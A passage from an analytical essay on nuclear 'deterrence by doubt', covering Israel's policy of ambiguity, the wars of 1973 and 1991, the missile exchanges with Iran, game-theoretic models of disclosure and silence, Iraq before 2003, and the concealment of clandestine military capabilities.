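| Location | Hides mobile missiles and stored warheads | Identifies no site as a nuclear base |
| Conditions of use | Promises never to use them first | Publishes no doctrine |

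China's secrecy is meant mainly to keep an attacker's targeting staff from finding the weapons they would need to destroy. Israel hides the same facts, but its unusual refusal to acknowledge the weapons does very little to confuse an attacker. Egypt's presidents Gamal Abdel Nasser and Anwar Sadat both said publicly that Israel had nuclear weapons. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside the plant. Two Israeli leaders have also come close to confirming the weapons. JURIST's *Iran, Israel, and the Risks of Nuclear War* reports that Shimon Peres, as prime minister, offered in 1995 to "give up the atom" in return for peace, and that Ehud Olmert made a similar slip in 2006.

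Israel is a poor example of deterrence by doubt, in which a rival cannot tell whether a state is armed at all. Its enemies believe it has nuclear weapons but are unsure how many it has, how well it protects them and what would make it use them. Israel's refusal to acknowledge the weapons is aimed mostly at Washington and neighbouring governments. It lets Washington avoid an open quarrel over proliferation and reduces the domestic pressure on neighbouring governments to build a bomb of their own.

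Outside estimates of the stockpile differ by a factor of about three. American researchers put it at about 90 warheads in November 2026, according to ynet's *מבנה עגול חדש בדימונה* (2026), an Israeli news report on a new round structure at Dimona. Cohen's earlier book chapter, *Israel*, gives a usual range of under 100 to 200 or more, and his 2019 study mentions figures as high as 300. Analysts start from the amount of plutonium the Dimona reactor could have produced, but they do not know the reactor's true power or how much of the plutonium went into warheads. At 4 kilograms of plutonium per warhead, the figure Wu used for China, 90 warheads would need 360 kilograms and 300 would need 1,200.

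Outsiders also have to guess how Israel would deliver the weapons. The researchers ynet cites think that F-15I and F-16I aircraft probably have a nuclear role and that the upgraded Jericho missile can fly 4,000 kilometres. The National's *Ageing reactor, six submarines and 50 missiles* (2026) gives the numbers of submarines and missiles in its headline. The submarines are German-built Dolphin-class boats, and the researchers think their unusually wide tubes may be meant for the Popeye Turbo cruise missile. Cohen writes that analysts widely presume the submarines are Israel's sea-based deterrent, but that nobody outside the government knows whether they carry nuclear weapons or whether any weapons aboard are assembled.

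That question may matter more than the number of warheads. If each of 90 warheads had an independent 10 per cent chance of surviving a first strike, at least one would almost certainly survive. But Israel is small. If it kept all its nuclear cores at three storage sites, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one site survived would be 27 per cent, whether the sites held 90 cores or 300. Adding one armed submarine at sea, with a 90 per cent chance of surviving, would raise the chance that some weapons survived to 93 per cent. If the attacker thought there was only an even chance that the submarine carried usable weapons, it would put that chance at 60 per cent.

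### The wars of 1973 and 1991

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked the Israeli forces occupying the Sinai Peninsula and the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967. By the next day Egypt had moved about 90,000 men and 850 tanks across the Suez Canal, and Syria had taken more than half of the Golan. *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory* (Cohen and Davis, 2012) describes how American officials had assumed until the last moment that Israel's overwhelming military superiority would deter an attack. Neither that superiority nor Israel's nuclear weapons prevented the war.

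The attackers held back from Israel's pre-1967 territory. Syrian commanders had orders to stop at the Jordan River unless they received further authorisation, and Egypt planned to seize only a strip of land along the canal. The best evidence that nuclear weapons influenced these limits comes from Sadat. *The Israeli “Nuclear Alert” of 1973* (Colby, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) reports that he told Ezer Weizman, an Israeli minister, in 1977 that he had never meant to go deeper into the Sinai because "he knew what Israel had".

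Sadat had other reasons to stop. His anti-aircraft missiles protected his army only near the canal, and when Egyptian tanks advanced beyond their cover on 14 October to take pressure off Syria, they suffered heavy losses. He was also fighting to break the diplomatic deadlock and make the United States push Israel to return the Sinai, and he had told Soviet officials in 1971 that ten centimetres of land across the canal would be enough.

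Scholars disagree about how much the nuclear weapons added. Shlomo Aronson argues that Arab planners may have feared a nuclear threat guarding the pre-1967 borders. Yair Evron thinks the weapons played no part, because Sadat never expected to get further than the mountain passes 30 or 40 kilometres east of the canal. Colby and colleagues think Israel's capability probably helped limit Sadat's aims, but that he gave it little attention in his planning because he expected Israel to use nuclear weapons only if its existence was at stake. Egypt's security archives are closed, so nobody can settle the matter.

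Even if Aronson is right, ambiguity did little to make Sadat stop. He had a fairly clear idea of when Israel would use the bomb, which he could work out without any Israeli announcement, so his decision did not depend on doubt about whether Israel had it.

On 7 October, with the war going badly, the Israeli defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked Meir's war cabinet to let him prepare for a possible nuclear demonstration. Meir and the other ministers refused. Colby and colleagues conclude that Israel probably took some early steps to ready its weapons or missiles, as a precaution rather than a signal. *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, also denies that Israel used its arsenal to send signals in the war.

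One possible exception is a separate incident on about 17 October, which Colby and colleagues describe in a footnote. Egypt had deployed Scud missiles that Israel feared might carry nuclear warheads. According to sources they consider credible, Israel's chief of staff then had a missile battery deployed without camouflage so that Soviet satellites would see it. If so, Israel made a nuclear threat to the Soviet government without saying anything in public.

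In January and February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel, most of them at Tel Aviv and Haifa. All carried conventional explosives, although Iraq also had chemical and biological weapons. Saddam Hussein told his advisers in January that he would use those weapons against Israel only in response to an attack with similar weapons. *Israel's nuclear amimut policy and its consequences* (2015) claims that Israel's policy has deterred unconventional attacks, and this is the strongest case for that claim.

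But Iraq also did not use chemical weapons against Saudi Arabia or the American-led armies, which Israel had not promised to protect. American nuclear weapons could explain Iraq's restraint in all three cases. In November 1990 Tariq Aziz, the foreign minister, warned his colleagues that a chemical attack would give the Americans an excuse for a nuclear one. Saddam also saw his chemical and biological weapons as a deterrent to keep in reserve, and he would have lost that deterrent by firing them first.

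Conventional missiles were enough for Saddam's purpose in any case. He hoped to provoke Israel into joining the war, which might have driven Arab states out of the American coalition. Israel stayed out at Washington's request. Cohen mentions an allegation that Israel put its nuclear forces on alert, but even if it did, there is no good way to separate the alert's effect on Saddam from that of the much larger American threat.

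### The missile exchanges with Iran

Iran first attacked Israel directly in April 2024, after an Israeli air strike killed Iranian generals in Damascus. It fired more than 300 drones and missiles, and Israel, the United States and other countries shot down nearly all of them. In October Iran fired nearly 200 ballistic missiles, mainly at air bases and an intelligence headquarters, and dozens got through. Israel's replies that year were limited, and at American urging it did not strike Iran's oil industry or main nuclear sites.

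The fighting was much heavier in June 2025. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders, and the United States joined in by bombing three nuclear sites. Over twelve days Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles, hitting several cities and a hospital in Beersheba. Another war began in late February 2026 with attacks that Modern Diplomacy's *Israeli Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) calls Israel's Operation Roaring Lion and America's Operation Epic Fury. Iran again responded with missiles. Iranian missiles have even reached Dimona, where one damaged a kindergarten pictured in The National.

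Iran had no nuclear weapons to hold back in these exchanges, and there is no public evidence that it used chemical or biological ones. In April 2024 it gave neighbouring governments notice of its attack, which helped the defenders and suggests that it wanted to avoid a wider war. But Israel's air force and the likelihood of American intervention were good reasons to avoid one, even without a nuclear threat. By June 2025 Iran's attacks seem to have been limited mainly by how many missiles it could launch while Israeli aircraft were hunting the launchers.

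Louis René Beres, a political scientist, chaired an advisory group on strategy under Prime Minister Ariel Sharon. In *Creating Israel's National Security Strategy* (2026), he argues that nuclear ambiguity prevents Israel from making graded nuclear threats, so Iran could keep firing conventional missiles even though only Israel had nuclear weapons.

The American experience is evidence against this. In June 2025 Iran also fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, although the United States openly has thousands of nuclear warheads. Iran gave warning of that attack too, and presumably did not expect a nuclear reply. Acknowledging a weapon does not persuade an enemy that its owner would use it in response to a limited conventional attack. An Israeli threat of nuclear retaliation for much larger conventional attacks might be more believable, but whenever Iran tested it, Israel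 would have to use nuclear weapons or back down.

### The case for selective disclosure

Beres makes a better argument about an enemy with its own nuclear weapons. In his JURIST essay, he warns that if Israel says nothing about how it protects its weapons, such an enemy might overestimate its chance of destroying them in a first strike. It might also doubt that the surviving weapons could get through its defences, or think them too destructive for Israel to use. He recommends "selective nuclear disclosure", in which Israel would gradually release some information about targets, basing, yields and protection. The information could leak out without an official announcement.

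Suppose a future nuclear-armed enemy puts the chance that Israel is armed at 98 per cent, the chance that some weapons would survive at 50 per cent, and the chances that they would get through and that Israel would use them at 90 per cent each. It then expects retaliation with a probability of

$$0.98\times0.5\times0.9\times0.9\approx0.40.$$

An official announcement that Israel has the bomb would raise this by less than one percentage point. Persuading the enemy that the chance of survival is 95 per cent would raise it to 75 per cent. On these figures, Beres is right that silence about survivability could be harmful, but Israel could break that silence without acknowledging its weapons. For example, it could publicise how long its submarines stay at sea without saying what they carry.

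Disclosure helps only against an enemy willing to accept a 40 per cent risk of nuclear retaliation but not a 75 per cent one. If a 5 per cent risk is enough to deter, as Healey thought it was for the Russians, the enemy would already be deterred at 40 per cent. The details that would best prove the weapons safe, such as their location and shelter, could also help the enemy find them.

Israel's enemies may not doubt its willingness to use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake. History News Network's *Nixon Papers Recall Concerns on Israel's Weapons* quotes Kissinger's warning to Nixon in July 1969 that the Israelis were "probably more likely than almost any other country" to use theirs, because they were one of the few peoples whose survival was genuinely threatened.

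Defenders of ambiguity weigh these modest gains against the diplomatic harm of open acknowledgement. It would break the 1969 understanding, under which the United States has given Israel political cover at international conferences on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to INSS, some of the Israelis who chose the policy feared that explicit nuclear deterrence would itself damage the country's security. *The evolution and future of Israeli nuclear ambiguity* (BenLevi, 2022) finds a high level of consensus behind the policy among Israel's security elite.

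Beres dismisses the fear that disclosure would lead neighbours to build their own bombs. He argues that states arm when they think their survival requires it, whatever Israel announces. Iraq, Syria and Iran all pursued nuclear programmes while Israel kept silent, which gives his argument some support. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* reports that Ali Shamkhani, a former Iranian defence minister, said in October 2025 that if he could go back to the 1990s he would support building a bomb.

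But ambiguity should be judged by its effect on the states it is meant to influence, such as Egypt, rather than on governments that would have sought the bomb anyway. Egypt has long known about Israel's weapons and has stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its leaders would learn nothing new from an Israeli announcement, but they would find their restraint harder to defend to their own public. We can only guess how much harder, because Israel has never made such an announcement.

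Cohen also wants Israel to acknowledge its weapons, but for different reasons. In his 2010 book *The Worst-Kept Secret*, he accepts that the policy gave Israel deterrence without the political damage of disclosure, but argues that it has outlived its usefulness because secrecy on this scale is incompatible with democracy at home and growing international demands for openness. His argument does not depend on disclosure making Israel safer from attack.

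Israel may not keep sole control over whether its weapons are officially confirmed. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction* describes growing pressure in Washington, including from members of Congress, to end the ambiguity. If the American government confirmed the weapons, Israel would lose much of the diplomatic benefit of silence, while its enemies would learn nothing about whether the weapons could survive a first strike.

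## Why silence need not be read as weakness

Beres wants Israel to show its enemies that its weapons would survive a first strike. Any state with a strong force could do the same, which raises the most serious theoretical objection to relying on secrecy. If proving their strength makes strong states safer, they will prove it, and rivals can conclude that a silent state is weak.

Suppose four equally common kinds of state would have 0, 10, 20 or 30 missiles left after an attack, and each can prove its number at no cost. If a state stays silent, a rival with no other information expects it to have the average, 15. States with 20 or 30 have more than that, so they invite inspectors. Only states with 0 or 10 are then silent, and the average falls to 5. This gives states with 10 a reason to invite inspectors too. Once they do, the rival knows that no silent state would have any missiles left.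 Economists call this process *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman worked it out in 1981 for sellers who can prove the quality of their goods, and Joel Sobel applied it to military strength in 1992.

Each step assumes that proof costs nothing, that the rival knows the state could provide it, and that a state is always safer when its rival thinks it stronger. It also assumes that every increase in the rival's estimate is worth having, which is less obvious because an attacker makes a yes-or-no decision. Suppose an attacker gains 10 by striking a weak state and loses 40 by striking a strong one. If $p$ is the chance that its target is strong, it strikes only if

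$$10(1-p)>40p,$$

which means that it holds back if $p$ is at least 20 per cent.

If 30 of 100 silent states are strong, the attacker leaves all 100 alone, and the strong ones gain nothing by proving their strength. Even if 12 of them did prove it, the other 18 would still protect the 70 weak states, because they would make up just over 20 per cent of the 88 states still silent. If a thirteenth proved its strength, the strong share of the silent states would fall below 20 per cent. The attacker would then strike silent states, and the remaining 17 strong ones would have to prove their strength quickly.

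Weak states would be unwise to count on this. With even a small chance of meeting an attacker that holds back only at 50 per cent, every strong state gains something by proving its strength, and the unravelling starts again. Weak states can reliably hide among strong ones only if the strong ones have a positive reason to stay silent.

### What keeps strong states quiet

A state may keep silent about forces it does have because proof can help an attacker aim at them. Suppose a state could prove that its 20 hidden missiles exist only by revealing where they are. If this cut each missile's chance of surviving an attack from 10 to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one survived would fall from 88 to 18 per cent. This reason for silence is strongest for fixed missiles, because a state can reveal how many mobile missiles it has without revealing where they are, as the Soviet Union did under START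 I. Secrecy can also help once a war starts, because an enemy that misjudges the forces it faces may choose the wrong plan.

Disclosure can also do diplomatic harm, as it would for Israel, or bring sanctions. A North Korean vice foreign minister once told visiting American scientists that if they reported back home that his country had nuclear weapons, "this may cause the U.S. to act against us".

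Proof of strength can even provoke an attack, because some enemies would rather strike a state before it grows too strong. Most of the theory concerns enemies that attack weakness, but *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) models a state that faces both kinds. One adversary is inclined to attack if the state is weak, and the other is inclined to attack pre-emptively if the state is building a strong force. Whether the state can stay silent in equilibrium depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

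For example, suppose a state's neighbour will attack if it puts the chance that the state is strong below 20 per cent, and a great power will attack if it puts that chance above 60 per cent. If both put it at 40 per cent, neither attacks. Proof of strength would lead the great power to attack, and proof of weakness would lead the neighbour to attack, so the state has reason to keep quiet whether it is strong or weak.

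Better intelligence can end this protection. Suppose both adversaries receive the same report on whether the state is strong, and such reports are right 60 per cent of the time. A report of strength raises their estimate of the probability that the state is strong from 40 to 50 per cent, and a report of weakness lowers it to 31 per cent, so neither attacks. If the reports are right 80 per cent of the time, the estimate moves to 73 or 14 per cent, and one of them attacks.

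### Baliga and Sjöström's model

A strong state may have reason to stay silent even if it has only one adversary and inspectors never make mistakes. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a big power that everyone knows to be armed and a small power that starts without advanced weapons. Only the big power knows how much it would gain from attacking, and only the small power knows whether its own government is "normal" or "crazy". A crazy government is rational but values the weapons more and might, for instance, share them with terrorists.

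The big power moves first by sending a message, which uses no resources and does not bind it to any action. The small power then decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and learns privately whether it has succeeded. Next it admits or refuses inspectors, who can establish whether it has weapons but not whether its government is crazy. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

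Let $a$ be the big power's gain from attacking, $c$ the extra loss from fighting an armed opponent, and $d$ the harm it expects if it leaves an armed small power alone. The big power's payoffs are as follows.

| | Small power armed | Small power unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Big power attacks | $a-c$ | $a$ |
| Big power holds back | $-d$ | $0$ |

The harm $d$ is much greater if the government is crazy. Suppose $a$ is 10 and $c$ is 62, while $d$ is 2 for a normal government and 102 for a crazy one. If one armed government in ten is crazy, $d$ averages 12 and the stakes match those of the earlier example, so attacking an armed small power leaves the big power 40 worse off than holding back. But if the big power is sure that the government is crazy, attacking leaves it 50 better off. It will attack any armed small power whose government it thinks is more likely than not to be crazy.

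An armed small power that admits inspectors proves that it can hurt an attacker, but the big power may then suspect that the small power's government is crazy. Baliga and Sjöström argue that this suspicion is reasonable. A crazy government gets more out of owning weapons in peacetime than a normal one does, so it gains more from preventing an attack and is more likely to try showing its weapons. A normal government with weapons may therefore prefer to refuse inspectors. An unarmed government refuses them too, since some big powers would attack if they knew it was defenceless. The unravelling never starts because the big power can't tell from silence which kind of government it faces.

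The model always has another equilibrium, in which the small power's weapons are never secret. There, the big power expects armed states to admit inspectors and correctly takes any refusal as a sign of weakness. Silence in the model therefore need not mean weakness, but whether it does depends on what the two sides have come to expect of each other.

Some more figures show how the two equilibria differ. Suppose a weapons programme costs the small power 5 and succeeds half the time, and that the small power loses 60 if it is attacked while unarmed and 10 if it is attacked while armed. It thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the big power is a *dove*, which would not attack even an unarmed state, and a 5 per cent chance that it is a *hawk*, which would attack in any case. The remaining 55 per cent is the chance that it is an *opportunist*, which would attack if it knew the small power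 was unarmed and hold back if it knew the small power was armed. That 55 per cent is made up of a 40 per cent chance that the big power is an opportunist that would gain less than 10 from the attack and a 15 per cent chance that it is one that would gain more.

If normal governments always armed, too few big powers would attack to make arming worthwhile, and if they never armed, so many would attack that they would regret not arming. In equilibrium, a normal government is therefore indifferent between arming and not arming. A programme costs 5 and saves 25 on average if an attack comes, so the government is indifferent when the chance of attack is 5/25, or 20 per cent. For the chance to be 20 per cent, an opportunist that would gain exactly 10 must be indifferent between attacking and not attacking. This happens if normal governments start a programme 44 per cent of the time, given that crazy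 governments always start one.

| | Silence | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a normal government starts a programme | 44% | 100% |
| Chance that the small power is armed | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of attack | 20% | 32.5% |
| Chance that an opportunist attacks an armed small power | about 4% | none |
| Normal government's expected loss, including the programme | 12 | 23 |

In this example, silence halves the chance that the small power has weapons and makes an attack less likely. Under full disclosure, every government tries to arm because being known to lack weapons is so dangerous, and those whose programmes fail are found to be unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that ambiguity can substitute for weapons, and that forcing inspections on a small power can push it to arm.

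Silence also causes mistaken attacks. An opportunist that would gain 30 by attacking an unarmed state will attack a silent one, and a quarter of the time it will face an armed opponent that it would have left alone had it known. If these determined opportunists were more common and mild ones rarer, the small power would do better with full disclosure.

Among big powers, opportunists often want inspections because they would act on the result. Doves and hawks have already made up their minds, so they care only about keeping the small power from arming. In a third equilibrium, some opportunists send a tough message that amounts to a demand for inspections, and the small power arms and shows what it has. Doves and hawks send a friendly message, and the small power responds by arming less often and staying silent. This equilibrium holds only if few of the friendly messages come from hawks. In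 the example, hawks make up 11 per cent of hawks and doves combined (5 of 45), and the small power will tolerate up to 20 per cent.

Whether silence replaces weapons also depends on what weapons cost. If they are so expensive that a normal government would not build them even under full disclosure, silence prevents no arming, and the big power gains nothing from knowing less. If they are very cheap, the small power will probably build them anyway. Between these extremes, there can be a range of costs at which silence prevents so much arming that every kind of big power prefers it, including the opportunists.

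### When inspections do better

Other models are less favourable to silence. *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen, 2012) models a strong state that can attack a weaker one, leave it alone or pay it to give up its weapons. The weaker state is either "motivated", meaning it wants nuclear weapons for their own sake, or "normal", meaning it would want them only for use in a war. The paper compares two versions of the model, one in which the strong state can see whether the weaker one has armed and one in which it cannot.

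Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the weaker state is motivated, and that only a motivated state would arm in peacetime. The strong state would lose 40 in a war against an armed opponent, 10 in a war against an unarmed one, and 60 if it left weapons in a motivated state's hands. If it cannot see who has armed, its expected loss is $0.2\times40+0.8\times10=16$ from attacking and $0.2\times60=12$ from holding back, so it holds back. If it can see the weapons, it knows that their owner is motivated, and it attacks because it would lose 40 rather than 60.

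In this case ignorance makes the strong state more cautious. With inspections, the danger of attack can lead even normal states to arm. But Benson and Wen find that this happens only if the weaker state would rather be armed and at war than unarmed and at peace, a preference few governments have. For the rest, when inspections are combined with the threat of attack, neither kind of state arms and there is no war.

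Benson and Wen divide cases into six regions, according to how badly a motivated state wants weapons and how much the strong state fears them. Silence makes war less likely in only one of the six. They conclude that deterrence by doubt is possible but rare, and point out that 190 countries have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, while only four remain outside it. But we cannot tell from the number of regions how often real disputes fall into each, and states have other reasons to join the treaty, including the civilian nuclear technology that members receive. Benson and Wen suggest India before its 1998 tests as an example of the one favourable region, but India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, so there was little doubt that it could build a bomb.

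They also ask whether a state can use doubt to extract payments. An earlier version of their model, in Benson and Wen (2010), *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, suggested that it could, because a worried rival might pay for proof of disarmament. The later comparison found that under any conditions where a silent state is sometimes paid, a state that allows inspections is always paid, because the rival knows what it is buying.

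Baliga and Sjöström disagree with Benson and Wen mainly because they assume different attackers. Baliga and Sjöström assume an opportunist that wants something weapons would stop it from taking, so a state that proves it is unarmed invites an attack. Benson and Wen assume a strong state that wants only to remove the weapons and has no reason to attack a state that has none. Silence is therefore more useful against a rival that wants territory or a change of government than against one that fears proliferation, but a real government may face both.

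### Doubt about an unfinished programme

An attacker will suspect a secret bomb only if the state could plausibly have built one. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann describes doubt as one of three ways a nuclear programme might deter before it has produced a weapon. A state can threaten to build a bomb if attacked, as a Yugoslav general did in 1977. It can rely on being able to build one and use it later in the same war, as Japan might, since a 1999 American estimate put it within a year of a bomb. Or it can let rivals suspect that it already has one.

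Doubt requires less foresight from the attacker than the other two methods. A leader who thinks the victim may already have a bomb does not need to imagine how it might build one during the war. But Fuhrmann considers doubt the most likely of the three to cause instability. A rival that thinks the bomb is nearly ready, or just finished, may decide to attack before the danger grows. An attacker may also expect to win, or to destroy the programme, before any retaliation.

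Fuhrmann's main example is Iraq in the Gulf War. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein ordered a crash programme to build a crude bomb by April 1991. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces, feared that Iraq might already have one and use it against his troops. The coalition still launched its ground attack on 24 February and freed Kuwait in four days. The episode is therefore evidence that an unfinished programme can worry an attacker, but not that it can deter one.

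### Iraq before 2003

According to Benson and Wen, the phrase "deterrence by doubt" comes from General Hamdani, a commander in Iraq's Republican Guard, who used it for Saddam's policy of keeping others unsure about his weapons of mass destruction. Iraq secretly destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in summer 1991 and disbanded the programmes soon afterwards, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center seminar notice. Yet Iraqi officials went on acting as if they had something to hide, even after Saddam ordered full cooperation with United Nations inspectors in August 1995.

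After the American-led invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group (ISG) searched Iraq for weapons of mass destruction and questioned Saddam and his ministers. It found no evidence that he had stocks of these weapons in 2003. It reported that he wanted above all to end the UN's economic sanctions, which required him to disarm, but that he also wanted to keep Iran from learning how weak he was. He thought the UN inspectors' failure to reach a firm conclusion gave Iran "pause". ISG judged that his government never resolved the contradiction between these aims.

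Saddam had some grounds for worrying about Iran. The two countries had fought from 1980 to 1988, and he believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives. A former Iraqi defence minister thought that without such weapons the army could survive the first two waves of an Iranian invasion but would be overrun by later ones. Between 1998 and 2003, however, Iraqi leaders regarded Iran as a long-term danger rather than an immediate one. There is no sign that Iran was planning an invasion and held back because of uncertainty about Iraq's weapons. Nor did that uncertainty stop smaller attacks. In April 2001 Iran fired more than 60 rockets at a base of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an Iranian opposition group that Iraq sheltered.

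The bluff may also explain less of Iraq's behaviour than its fame suggests. ISG warned that its witnesses were prisoners who feared prosecution and could compare stories, and one of them said Saddam never discussed deception as a policy. Saddam also had personal reasons to obstruct inspectors. A former official told ISG that in 1998 Saddam kept them out of a Ba'ath Party headquarters because he thought they could reveal his position to American bombers, although he had no weapons there to hide.

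*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) offers another explanation that does not depend on Iran. Iraq had lied about its weapons for years. Each admission made the lifting of sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept them in place. Saddam had difficulty controlling his own officials, which made matters worse. This account fits the years of half-hearted cooperation well, though it does not rule out that Saddam also saw some benefit in Iran's uncertainty.

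By late 2002, as an American attack became more likely, Saddam was trying to remove the doubt about his weapons. He told his officials to cooperate completely with the inspectors, who carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between November and March. He also told his generals that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Many of them had believed he was keeping some in reserve, and their morale dropped sharply. Even the minister in charge of military industry began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something, because he could not understand why the United States would make such accusations without irrefutable evidence.

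Iraq could not prove that it was unarmed, because it had destroyed many weapons in July 1991 without keeping proper records. In the unravelling argument, a strong state only has to show its weapons, but a weak state that wants to show it has none must account for everything it once had and every place weapons could be. Iraq was also moving military equipment to protect it from American missiles, which looked to Western intelligence services like further concealment.

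Doubt about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction could deter Iran but provoke the United States. Saddam believed Iran would attack if it thought Iraq was weak, while the United States was threatening to attack because it thought Iraq had these weapons. He needed Iran to think the chance that Iraq had them was fairly high and the United States to think it was low, but both governments would see the same results from public inspections.

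The attacks of 11 September 2001 made this position more dangerous. In Baliga and Sjöström's terms, Americans became more worried about a government that might share its weapons with terrorists. Suppose the big power in the earlier example raises its estimate of the chance that the small power is crazy from 10 to 30 per cent, and normal governments arm as often as before. The chance that the small power has weapons rises from 25 to 31 per cent, because crazy governments always try to arm. An opportunist that would gain 10 from attacking an unarmed state was indifferent before, but now loses about 9 on average by attacking and about 16 by holding back. The greater suspicion of weapons therefore encourages it to attack.

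The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam failed to grasp how much American attitudes had shifted after September 2001. As late as the end of 2002, he had persuaded himself that the United States would not invade, because it feared casualties and already had the military presence it wanted in the region.

His ambiguity may not have caused the war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians into those who think the Bush administration mainly wanted protection from Iraqi weapons and terrorism and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second group is right, proof that Iraq was unarmed might have removed the best public argument for the invasion without removing the motive.

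The invasion is also a limited test of doubt as a deterrent. The American government said it was confident that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and it attacked anyway. If it believed this, openly displaying such weapons would not have deterred it either. Iraq's supposed weapons were too weak to deter the United States, whatever their effect on Iran, though a suspected nuclear weapon might have deterred it.

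### How many weapons silence can replace

Silence replaces weapons at a rate that depends on what the attacker stands to gain and lose. If it gains $G$ by striking a weak state and loses $L$ by striking a strong one, it holds back when the chance of strength is at least

$$p^*=\frac{G}{G+L}.$$

Each strong state that stays silent can therefore shelter up to $L/G$ weak ones. If an attacker stands to gain 10 and lose 40, one strong state shelters four weak ones. If the gain rises to 40, perhaps because a war has already begun, it shelters only one. If the gain stays at 10 but strong states build more weapons and the loss doubles to 80, each shelters eight. The weak are safer because others have armed, so silence reduces the number of states that need weapons, but some still need them.

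The same rule applies to a single state whose rival cannot see whether it has armed. Silence deters the rival only if the rival thinks there is at least a 20 per cent chance that the state has armed. Benson and Wen point out that if silence deters attacks, the state has no reason to pay for weapons. But a rival that understands this will not believe that the state has any, and silence will no longer deter it.

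Baliga and Sjöström answer that silence never deters every attack. A normal government in the earlier example arms some of the time only because it still faces a 20 per cent chance of attack. If that risk disappeared, it would stop arming, and its rivals would soon have no reason to hold back. The government has to arm often enough to sustain their belief that it may be armed, but not every time, which saves it money. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* reaches a related conclusion for two states that begin with no secrets. Each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about how much military strength it has built, even though this creates a risk of war.

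A government builds a bomb whenever the programme's cost is low enough, but a rival that does not know the cost can only estimate how likely that is. Baliga and Sjöström note that the rival therefore faces the same uncertainty as if the government decided by lottery.

A state that has already shown some strength can much more easily keep its rivals' estimates of its forces high. After China's tests, nobody doubted that it had nuclear weapons, so its silence only had to leave rivals unsure whether they had found every weapon. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and its reputation for having them lasted after the weapons were gone. But it could not renew that reputation without rearming, which would have ended any hope of getting the sanctions lifted.

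## What secrecy costs the side that hides

China's rivals at least knew that it had the bomb, whereas a force that a rival has never heard of cannot deter that rival, however well it would survive an attack. In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth after any nuclear attack, but has not yet told the Americans when an American general orders an attack. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) uses the film to introduce a problem that real governments face.

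### Strength that rivals cannot see

The film's machine would have worked just as well if Moscow had announced it, but some real weapons would be less effective if announced. Green and Long call a military capability *clandestine* if it relies on a weakness that the enemy could repair once it knew about it. One of their examples is a reported American effort to disable North Korean missiles with computer and electronic attacks. If Washington keeps such a capability secret, North Korea has no reason to fear it. If Washington claims to have it but gives no details, North Korea may not believe the claim. A demonstration would be convincing, but North Korea might then find the weakness and fix it.

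Proof that a small hidden nuclear force would survive an attack can help a rival find it.

In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019), Green and Long argue that revealing a capability is safer when its owner has other ways of doing the same job and the rival would need a long time to respond. In 1983, after Soviet aircraft shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying about it. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their codes and procedures quickly. But Washington said nothing about Canopy Wing, an alleged programme to disrupt the Soviet command system, because Moscow could have repaired the weaknesses it relied on fairly easily.

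A state that keeps all its missiles in one tunnel network should say little about the tunnels. If it also had armed submarines at sea, it could reveal more about the tunnels at less risk.

Green and Long's main evidence is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In a podcast from International Security (2021), Long explains that in the 1960s the United States could track these submarines and believed their movements would give it unusually good warning of a major war. American officials kept the tracking secret because they had few other sources of warning and expected that the Soviet Union could soon fix the vulnerability if it found out. A spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy man, revealed the tracking to the Soviet Union, which then developed missiles with a much longer range so its submarines could stay close to home under the protection of its own forces.

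The United States needed years to recover part of its ability to find Soviet submarines. Once it had, in the 1980s, its admirals began discussing submarine hunting openly, including in testimony to Congress, because they were confident that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build truly quiet boats even if they knew what was wrong. One former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show Moscow that the problem was too hard to overcome.

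The American choices in both decades fit the two conditions. But this is a single rivalry, and much else changed between the 1960s and the 1980s, including the Reagan administration's general wish to look strong. There is less evidence that the openness worked. Long judges it "fairly effective", but American officials' accounts of their intentions cannot establish how Soviet leaders reacted. Openness about a counterforce capability can also give the other side more reason to fire early in a crisis.

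Long thinks disclosure is most useful in peacetime, when it can influence what a rival builds. If a state reveals a secret to end a crisis, the rival can back down, repair the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. A state that relies on hidden missiles therefore has a reason to establish a reputation early, while it still has time to change the hiding places.

A state can also reveal what a weapon does without revealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft could evade radar, but fed it false information about the technology. The CIA reported in 1988 that it had no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting such aircraft. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, recommends this kind of partial disclosure.

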